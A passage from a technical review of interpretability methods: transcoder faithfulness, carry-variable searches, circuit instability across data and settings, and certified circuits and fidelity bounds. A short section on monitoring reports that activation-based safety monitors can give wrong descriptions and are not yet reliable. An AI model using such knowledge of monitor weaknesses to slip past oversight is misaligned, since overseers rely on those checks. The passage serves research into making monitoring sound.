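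To fix this, Olah proposes Jacobian matching, which trains the transcoder to respond to small changes in its input as the original layer does. In effect, this makes a perturbation test part of the training. It removed the memorised feature in the toy model, although some of the remaining features were still slightly wrong. A transcoder might learn to satisfy the new objective without reproducing the layer's computation, and Olah does not expect a perfect match to be desirable in real networks, where neurons that represent several things at once blur the response. Olah asks readers to treat all of this as preliminary.

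Olah also argues that a transcoder's computation cannot differ too much from the original model's, because the transcoder has to match the original after every layer. Similarly, two sorting algorithms that have to agree on the contents of memory after every step are probably the same algorithm. The cross-layer transcoders in *Circuit Tracing* weaken this constraint because their features can write directly to later layers and bypass the steps in between.

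Ameisen and colleagues gave an 18-layer model the analogy "Zagreb is to Croatia as Copenhagen is to ...". With ordinary transcoders, the attribution graph contained a chain of seven Copenhagen features in successive layers, as well as Copenhagen and Denmark features that reinforced each other. Cross-layer transcoders collapsed the chain into features in the first layer, which made the graph much easier to read but hid the reinforcement. If the original network works through such reinforcement, the simpler graph misrepresents it.

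*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates the problem in a Boolean network with a known mechanism, where the transcoder rewrote a multi-step circuit as a sum of one-step circuits. Suppose a network first computes p = x₁ AND x₂ and then y = p AND x₃. A single early feature that detects all three inputs could write directly to y and give the correct output for all eight inputs. But if all inputs are 1 and we force p to 0, the original network outputs 0 while the single-feature version still outputs 1.

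### A search for a carry variable that failed

Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, tested whether Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, an open language model, adds numbers using an internal variable for the carry. This explanation was plausible but failed under every intervention, the reverse of the cases above, in which explanations look better than they are. Dalton tested an early version of the model trained on example answers and the final version, which had also learned from preferences and from automatically checked answers.

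Linear probes on the activations at the end of the prompt correctly identified whether a column received a carry in 71% of cases for the early version and 74% for the final one, compared with 57% for always guessing the more common outcome. Changing the activation along the probe's direction affected the model's answer no more than changing it along a random direction.

Dalton then used distributed alignment search to look for a larger subspace. The training examples were pairs of problems that isolate the carry, such as these:

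- 2347 + 1125 = 3472, in which the last column passes a carry to the tens
- 2341 + 1121 = 3462, in which it does not

If we swap only the carry from the second problem into the first, the answer should change from 3472 to 3462, with every other digit the same. This happened in 1 of 64 held-out pairs (1.6%) for the early version and 8 (12.5%) for the final one. The learned subspaces took up about half of the layer's 4,096 dimensions, so they were not too small. Scores were also low on the pairs used to choose between candidate subspaces, at 3.1% and 9.4%, so the search had not merely memorised its examples.

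Copying complete activations for eight successive words or word fragments did no better. In another 64 pairs, it never produced the predicted answer.

These results are evidence against a carry variable that sits in one place and that a linear map can isolate, but they do not show that the model lacks a carry. Dalton lists several other possibilities, including a representation spread over many positions or layers, a non-linear one, and a poor choice of where to intervene. Later layers could also compensate for the swap by recomputing the carry from the original digits, which remain in the prompt. In Llama 3.1 8B, as described earlier, a flexible linear map did find a carry variable, but the model apparently did not use it. The success or failure of a swap therefore does not settle whether a network uses the variable.

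### Explanations that hold for some inputs

Scores like 12.5% or 78% are hard to interpret. An explanation with an IIA of 78% might be roughly right for all inputs, or exactly right for most and useless for the rest. In the second case, it makes sense to find out which inputs the explanation covers.

In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) used different explanations for different inputs. They trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers. The network stored the numbers separately in the first four layers and had finished adding them by layer 11. No single explanation fitted the layers in between. The best partial-sum explanation, that the network had added the first two numbers, had only an intermediate interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). The network seemed to be at different stages of the calculation for different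 inputs.

Pîslar and colleagues' method tests swaps between every pair of inputs. For each candidate explanation, it then collects the largest group of inputs it can find on which swaps succeed often enough. Inputs that no candidate covers are assigned to a trivial explanation, that the network simply produces the answer. This explanation is never wrong but does not describe the mechanism, so they measure the strength of a combined explanation by the share of inputs that its nontrivial explanations cover.

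They also tested this on a logic task with 64 possible inputs, such as "not (not X and Y)". When they required every swap to succeed, single explanations covered at most half the inputs, while two of the combinations covered 75% and 88%. When they required only 80% of swaps to succeed, every explanation covered all the inputs, so the combinations no longer had an advantage. How much of a network someone can claim to explain therefore depends heavily on how many failed swaps they accept.

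Choosing inputs after seeing which ones work carries a risk similar to the earlier problem of choosing a range of interventions to suit an explanation. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, reduce this risk by training a classifier to predict whether the explanation will hold for new inputs. They call each group of inputs a bucket and require swaps to succeed in both directions for 98% of the pairs in it.

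In one task, Gemma-2-2B read ten short statements like "John fills a cup with beer" and answered a question about one of them. According to the explanation, the model stores the position of the relevant statement and looks up the answer there. Swaps succeeded in both directions for only 24% of all pairs, and the explanation worked mainly for the first three statements and the last one. A classifier that used only this rule selected new inputs with an IIA of 90%, and one that used the model's internal features reached 98%. The explanation is therefore accurate for a limited set of inputs, which a classifier can identify in advance.

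Buckets can also show what is missing from an explanation. Li and colleagues trained GPT-2 small to compute

output = (A and B) or C

and found an early location where swapping the supposed output value worked 78% of the time. In the bucket where it worked, "A and B" was almost always false, so the output was simply equal to C. The location stored C and had looked like the output only because the two usually agreed. Repeating the analysis for "A and B" recovered the full structure and ruled out the equivalent formula "(A or C) and (B or C)".

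However, high accuracy within a bucket is informative only if the relevant variable takes different values within that bucket. In a third task, Li and colleagues looked for the part of Llama-3.1-8B's activations that represents the language spoken in a city. IIA was 14.3% overall, but about 98% among English-speaking cities and among Spanish-speaking cities. Swapping the language between two English-speaking cities should change nothing, so a part of the network with no effect would pass this test perfectly. Li and colleagues rightly conclude that the subspace does not represent language in general.

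### From complete explanations to monitoring

The difficulty of explaining whole networks has influenced what the leading laboratories work on. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical safety problems directly. A year later, Lindsey (2026) described a similar shift at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Anthropic's team had long aimed to decompose models into components and explain how these interact, but it now concentrates on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as investigating misbehaviour and detecting problems that do not appear in a model's written reasoning. The work is urgent partly because newer models can solve more problems without writing their reasoning down.

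Translating activations into text has proved easier than fully explaining a network's mechanisms. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. The training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not explicitly reward true descriptions, so a description can score well and still be wrong, just as a transcoder can match a layer's outputs without correctly representing how the layer computes them. They therefore checked their case studies with independent methods, including changing the prompt. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but according to Lindsey they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

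## Repeating the analysis with different data and settings

The studies in this section keep the network fixed and vary how researchers search for its explanation, so differences between the circuits they find cannot come from changes in the network's mechanism.

### How small differences in data lead to different circuits

A circuit search usually begins by scoring every edge, meaning every connection through which one component passes a signal to another:

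importance of an edge = output with the edge's signal replaced − normal output

The replacement signal comes from a corrupted prompt, such as one with different names. The score is the change in an output measure, such as the model's preference for the correct name. If replacing the signal lowers this preference from 3 to 2, the score is −1. The search averages each edge's scores over many prompts and keeps the edges with the largest effects.

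Exact scores require a separate run for every edge and prompt, and GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges. Researchers therefore often use edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates all the scores at once from gradients. A refined version, EAP-IG, averages the gradients over several steps between the corrupted and the normal prompt.

Méloux and colleagues found that even exact scores in GPT-2 small vary from prompt to prompt, with a standard deviation of about half the mean. With EAP, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean. Averaging over prompts reduces this noise, but small differences that remain can still change which edges make the cut-off. If two edges have average scores of 0.50 and 0.49 and only one fits in the circuit, a tiny change in the data can replace one with the other.

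They then compared finished circuits from GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version. The tasks were the sentences about two people, subject-verb agreement, and Greater-Than, in which the model has to end a sentence about a war with a later year than the one in which it began. They used two measures:

- The Jaccard index, or overlap, is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number of edges that appear in at least one of them. If one circuit has edges a, b, c and d and another has c, d and e, they share two of five edges, so the index is 0.4.
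- Circuit error is the share of inputs on which the circuit's answer differs from the full model's. If they differ on 20 of 100 prompts, the error is 0.2, whether or not the model's answers are correct.

The main test was a bootstrap, in which 100 new samples were drawn from each dataset with replacement, so some prompts appeared several times and others not at all. Other tests used entirely new datasets and paraphrased prompts.

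| What changed | Average overlap | Average circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap samples | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| New datasets | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.150 |

Two circuits of equal size with an overlap of 0.561 share about 72% of their edges.

The last two rows look more different than they are because the paraphrasing experiment left out subject-verb agreement, where the Llama circuits have errors of over 70%. For the five model-task combinations in all three experiments, the average error is 0.16 with new datasets and 0.15 with paraphrases.

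Oddly, resampling the same prompts disrupts circuits more than using new prompts does. Méloux and colleagues suggest that individual edges fluctuate with the sample, while the general mechanism is more robust to rewording. The experiments may also have differed in some other way. For sentences about two people, Llama-3.2-1B's circuits had an error of 0.66 in the bootstrap and 0.15 with new datasets, a larger gap than one would expect from resampling alone.

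The paper tentatively proposes calling a circuit stable if its average overlap across at least 100 bootstrap samples exceeds 0.8. Of the eight combinations in the bootstrap, only GPT-2 on subject-verb agreement meets this standard, and there the search appears to select the same single edge every time.

### When different circuits have the same error

Méloux and colleagues also kept the data fixed and changed the search settings. The table shows the results for the instruction-tuned Llama model. Overlap is measured against the median circuit, which summarises all seven circuits.

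| Setting | Greater-Than: error | Edges | Overlap | Two people: error | Edges | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.20 | 23 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 3 | 0.29 |
| EAP-IG | 0.20 | 16 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 7 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG, median instead of sum | 0.20 | 10 | 0.09 | 0.69 | 6 | 1.00 |
| EAP-IG, steps between activations instead of inputs | 0.20 | 17 | 0.10 | 0.69 | 12 | 0.13 |
| Gradients at the two end points only | 0.20 | 16 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 9 | 0.07 |
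| EAP-IG, average activations as replacements | 0.19 | 28 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 7 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG, average activations for each position | 0.41 | 33 | 0.30 | 0.82 | 6 | 1.00 |

On Greater-Than, six of the seven circuits have almost the same error, but their overlap with the median circuit ranges from 0.086 to 1, so they look like competing explanations that fit equally well. On the other task, every circuit disagrees with the model on at least 69% of inputs. None of these circuits is a good explanation, so the differences between them are weak evidence that several good explanations exist.

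The Greater-Than result may have a similar problem. The first five settings all take their replacement signals from corrupted prompts, and their errors are identical within each task even though their circuits differ. The error changes mainly when the replacement signals change. The circuits may therefore contribute so little that an empty circuit would score about the same. Measuring an empty circuit's error would test this.

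The GPT-2 results include a more promising case. Two searches on the sentences about two people returned circuits with 5 and 20 edges that shared only one edge, and each disagreed with the model on only about 10% of inputs. The same check with an empty circuit would be useful here too.

The instability also has limits. When the team varied many settings at once for GPT-2 on Greater-Than and collected 330 circuits, only 464 of the 32,491 edges appeared in any of them. About half of these were in at least 10% of the circuits, and a handful were in more than 80%. The overlap measure treats all edges as equally important, so it could miss a stable core of edges when the rest vary.

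Méloux and colleagues warn that instability does not prove non-identifiability, since better methods might remove some of it.

### Better scores and different phrasings

In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) tried to separate removable noise from real differences. Their method, CEAP, corrects a flaw in how EAP-IG combines gradients.

Suppose an edge carries a signal a that adds max(0, a − 1) to the output, so it has no effect until a exceeds 1. As we move from the corrupted prompt to the normal one, a rises from 0 to 1 in the first tenth of the path and from 1 to 2 in the rest, so the edge changes the output by 1. EAP-IG multiplies the total change in the signal, 2, by the average gradient, 0.9, and gets 1.8. It could therefore rank this edge above one with a true effect of 1.5. CEAP weights the gradient at each step by how much the signal changes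 there, and gets the correct answer of 1.

Wu and colleagues compared circuits found using four samples of 1,000 prompts each, in GPT-2 and Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. Across samples, circuits from CEAP overlapped at least as much as those from EAP-IG, and often more, and they reproduced the models' behaviour about equally well. So at least part of the instability comes from the scoring method.

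For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, circuits for individual prompts fell into two groups according to the sentence template. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but shared almost nothing between groups. Wu and colleagues conclude that the model uses different circuits for different phrasings of the same task. If so, a circuit should change when the phrasing does, and a single circuit for the whole task may not exist. This is consistent with the high overlap under paraphrasing in the previous experiments, because a circuit averaged over many prompts can stay the same even if the circuits for individual prompts differ.

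They also explain why a circuit that works well on average can score terribly on a single prompt. The score they examine is

unfaithfulness = |1 − (change in the circuit's output ÷ change in the model's output)|

where both changes are from the corrupted prompt to the normal one. If the model's output changes by 0.8 and the circuit's by 0.6, the unfaithfulness is 0.25. If they change by 0.01 and 0.21, the gap is still 0.2, but the unfaithfulness is 20. Extreme scores therefore often mean that the model barely responded to the prompt, not that the circuit is unusually bad.

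### Whether different circuits do different things

Two circuits can share few edges and still carry out the same computation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests this with a copying task. Each prompt contains a short series of words, a target word, some unrelated words, and then the same series again. The model has to repeat the target. The task stays the same, but the words come from one of four frequency bands, from fairly rare to very common, or from a mixture of all four.

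Across five Pythia models and three repetitions, the search produced 75 circuits. Circuits for different bands had different edges, and those for rarer words were larger. However, edges found in only one band also improved performance in the others. In every model except the smallest, the edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Internal states could also be swapped between bands. Repeated searches within a single band produced different circuits too. The search therefore seems to pick one of many interchangeable sets of edges, so the differences between bands are not good evidence that the models handle rare words with a special mechanism.

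A control experiment suggests that the tests would have detected a real difference. The researchers trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from memory after another, and confirmed that the two rules relied on different components. The same analysis found differences in both structure and function. It could still miss accuracy differences smaller than about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, or mechanisms that differ only between word positions or between features inside a component.

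The result also depends on how one tests a circuit. Suppose a circuit contains the edge from head A to head B. A strict test keeps only that edge, while a common, more lenient test keeps every outgoing connection of A. The lenient test kept many edges that the search had rejected, which raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points and hid the differences between circuits.

This finding weakens the inference that different circuits implement different algorithms, which Wu and colleagues draw for sentence templates. They do report a case where using one prompt's circuit to encourage plural verbs in another prompt encouraged singular verbs instead. But testing each template's circuit on all the other templates would give stronger evidence.

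*All Circuits Lead to Rome* deliberately searches for alternative circuits by penalising each new circuit for overlapping with the others. It finds that several structurally distinct circuits for one task can all be faithful, sparse and complete. This is better evidence for multiple explanations than getting different circuits from an unstable search, because each circuit meets the usual criteria.

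### Thousands of reasonable analyses of one behaviour

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) asks how much these differences would matter to an auditor. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document how their systems work. If circuits are to serve as evidence, two competent analysts should reach compatible conclusions about the same system.

Mahale varied seven choices an analyst must make, using only options from published software, and tested them on GPT-2 small with the sentences about two people. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement of where in the network most of it lies and how large it is. One of the seven scoring objectives crashed every time, which left 15,840 combinations of settings. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the required standard.

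The two statements differed in 73.2% of pairs. The most common statement (41% of the total) was that a large circuit in the early layers produced the behaviour, and the second most common (28%) was that a small circuit in the late layers did. The median overlap between paired circuits was 0.04.

The next table shows how often statements still differ if all analysts agree on one choice. Circuit size is an outcome of the analysis, not one of the seven choices.

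| What all analysts agree on | Pairs with different statements |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.2% |
| Metric for judging the circuit | 59.4% |
| What replaces the removed signals | 70.1% |
| Objective for scoring edges | 70.2% |
| Threshold for accepting a circuit | 70.7% |
| Type of corrupted prompt | 70.9% |
| Wording of the prompts | 72.3% |
| Random sample of prompts | 73.1% |
| Circuit size | 27.5% |

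Much of the disagreement therefore comes from differences in size. About 60% of the accepted circuits had either 10 or 10,000 edges, the smallest and largest sizes in the study, so many pairs contain one of each. Among random circuits of the same size, 42.3% of pairs differed, so the searches do find real information. The 27.5% figure also averages over size groups with very different rates of disagreement. All circuits with 5,000 or more edges gave the same statement, while between 34% and 58% of pairs differed in each smaller size group.

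The sample is also uneven across metrics. Almost every analysis was accepted under one metric and 78% were rejected under another, so just over half of the accepted circuits come from a single metric.

Mahale then tested whether the circuits are interchangeable, as those in the copying task seemed to be, by comparing which prompts the two circuits in each pair answered correctly. They agreed on 60% of prompts, which is close to what chance could produce. If two circuits each answer 70% of prompts correctly and their errors are unrelated, they would agree on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this and is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Here kappa was 0.015, and Mahale concludes that the circuits do not all implement one mechanism.

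This conclusion is too strong. A third of the circuits had only 10 edges, and circuits of that size were right about 51% of the time, no better than guessing between the two names. Their disagreement shows that they do not work, which is no evidence that they use different mechanisms. Even the largest circuits, which were right 95% of the time, could disagree while sharing a mechanism, because two imperfect copies of it could easily fail on different prompts. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* used one search method and varied the words, while Mahale varied methods, metrics and sizes, so circuits may be interchangeable in the first study but not in the second.

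Mahale studied one model and one task, and had planned but not yet run a replication on a second model. Even so, an auditor who sees only one of these statements cannot tell how many other analyses would contradict it.

To report this, *CIRCUS* (2026) runs many analyses, counts how often each edge appears, and divides the edges into a stable core, edges that depend on the settings, and noise. These counts depend on which analyses are run, so appearing in 90% of them does not mean that an edge has a 90% chance of being real.

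### Guaranteeing a circuit against changes in the data

Counting votes can also provide a mathematical guarantee. The method of Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, works with any circuit search:

1. Delete each example from the dataset at random with probability p.
2. Run the search on the examples that remain.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often each component is selected.
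4. Keep a component if its share of the votes is reliably above a threshold t, such as 95%. Rule it out if the share of votes against it is above t, and otherwise abstain.

Suppose someone then replaces r examples in the dataset. With probability pʳ, a vote deletes all of them and its result is the same as before. The replacements can therefore lower a component's share of the votes by at most 1 − pʳ. A component that had more than t keeps its majority as long as t − (1 − pʳ) is at least one half, which gives

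r = log(1.5 − t) / log p, rounded down

The same limit applies to added and deleted examples. The main image experiments used p = 0.6 and t = 0.95. With these values, one replacement can lower a share from 95% to 55%, but two can lower it to 31%, so the guarantee covers a change to one of the 50 images in each class.

The paper states that the certified circuit stays the same, but its proof establishes something weaker. A component with 96% of the votes keeps a majority after one change, but its share could fall to 56%. The procedure, if repeated, would then abstain on that component and leave it out of the circuit. It could also add a component on which it originally abstained.

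For language, Anani and colleagues report guarantees against up to 59 changes, although each dataset had only 100 prompts. They obtained these guarantees by deleting each prompt with a probability of 99%. Each vote therefore uses one prompt on average, and about 37% of votes (0.99¹⁰⁰) use none. An edge can receive more than 85% of the votes only if the search usually selects it even without data. If the software avoids empty samples, this problem disappears, but the formula overstates how many changes are covered. The same deletion rate is less of a problem with larger datasets. With 1,000 images per class, each vote uses about ten images, and certified circuits still outperformed ordinary ones.

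| ResNet-101, an image network | Full network | Ordinary circuit | Certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ImageNet | 78% | 83% | 95% |
| Accuracy on ImageNet-A (images chosen to fool classifiers) | 7% | 60% | 94% |

The certified circuits were also smaller, with 34% of the components on ImageNet versus 70% for ordinary circuits. In GPT-2, they matched or exceeded the accuracy of ordinary circuits with up to 80% fewer edges. Simple majority voting helped less than the stricter threshold, so averaging alone does not explain the gains in the image network.

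But the accuracy figures can mislead, because each circuit is for one class, such as crocodiles, and the test uses only images of that class. A circuit that always output "crocodile" would score 100%. A circuit that is right 94% of the time where the network is right 7% of the time may be a better crocodile detector, but it does not faithfully describe what the network does with those images.

The guarantee also covers only changes to the dataset. It does not cover changes to the scoring rule, the replacement signals or the target size, though choices of this kind produced Mahale's conflicting statements. A certified circuit can still be wrong, since a search that returned the same circuit for every dataset would qualify for a guarantee against any number of changes to the data.

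### Guaranteeing a score

Asiaee's certified interventional fidelity puts error bounds on the score of a finished explanation. Researchers first state which inputs and interventions their claim covers and how they score each test. They then estimate the average score over all of those inputs and interventions.

As mentioned earlier, the resulting confidence interval stays valid even if researchers keep checking it. Asiaee achieves this with an imaginary bet. To show that an explanation disagrees with the network on fewer than 10% of interventions, we assume that the rate is 10% and bet against this assumption, starting with a capital of 1. At the largest permitted stake, each agreement multiplies the capital by 1.05 and each disagreement multiplies it by 0.55. If the rate really is 10%, the average multiplier is

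0.9 × 1.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 1

so the bet is fair, and the chance that the capital ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. If it does reach 20, we can reject the assumption with 95% confidence, however often we looked. This takes 62 agreements in a row, compared with 29 if we had fixed the number of tests in advance. In the experiments, even an exact copy of the network needed 64 tests. A simpler method that is also valid under repeated checking needed 889.

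Asiaee also applied the method to GPT-2's circuits for the sentences about two people. Each test runs the model on a corrupted prompt, restores the circuit's attention heads to their normal activations, and measures how much of the preference for the correct name returns. If the preference is 3 on the normal prompt, −1 on the corrupted one and 2.8 with the heads restored, the circuit has recovered 3.8 of the 4 points lost, or 95%.

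| Heads in the circuit | Average recovery | Tests to certify 90% | Tests to certify 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 96.4% | 110 | 840 |
| 7 | 95.9% | 118 | 1,545 |
| 13 | 97.2% | 102 | 357 |

All three circuits receive both certificates, so the certificates don't identify which one is the right explanation. They show that restoring these heads is enough to bring back most of the behaviour, but not that the other heads are irrelevant. The score also caps recovery at 100%, so a repair that overshoots the normal preference counts as perfect.

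The choice of score can also change the result. In one of the simplified digit networks described earlier, with half of the units swapped on average, fidelity was 67% when Asiaee counted matching answers, but 58% when the score was based on the full probabilities. Both figures can have valid error bounds because they measure different things.

Researchers who test many circuits and report the best one need a further correction. With 20 candidates, they can simply require 99.75% confidence for each instead of 95%. The count has to include every candidate they tested, even those they discarded.
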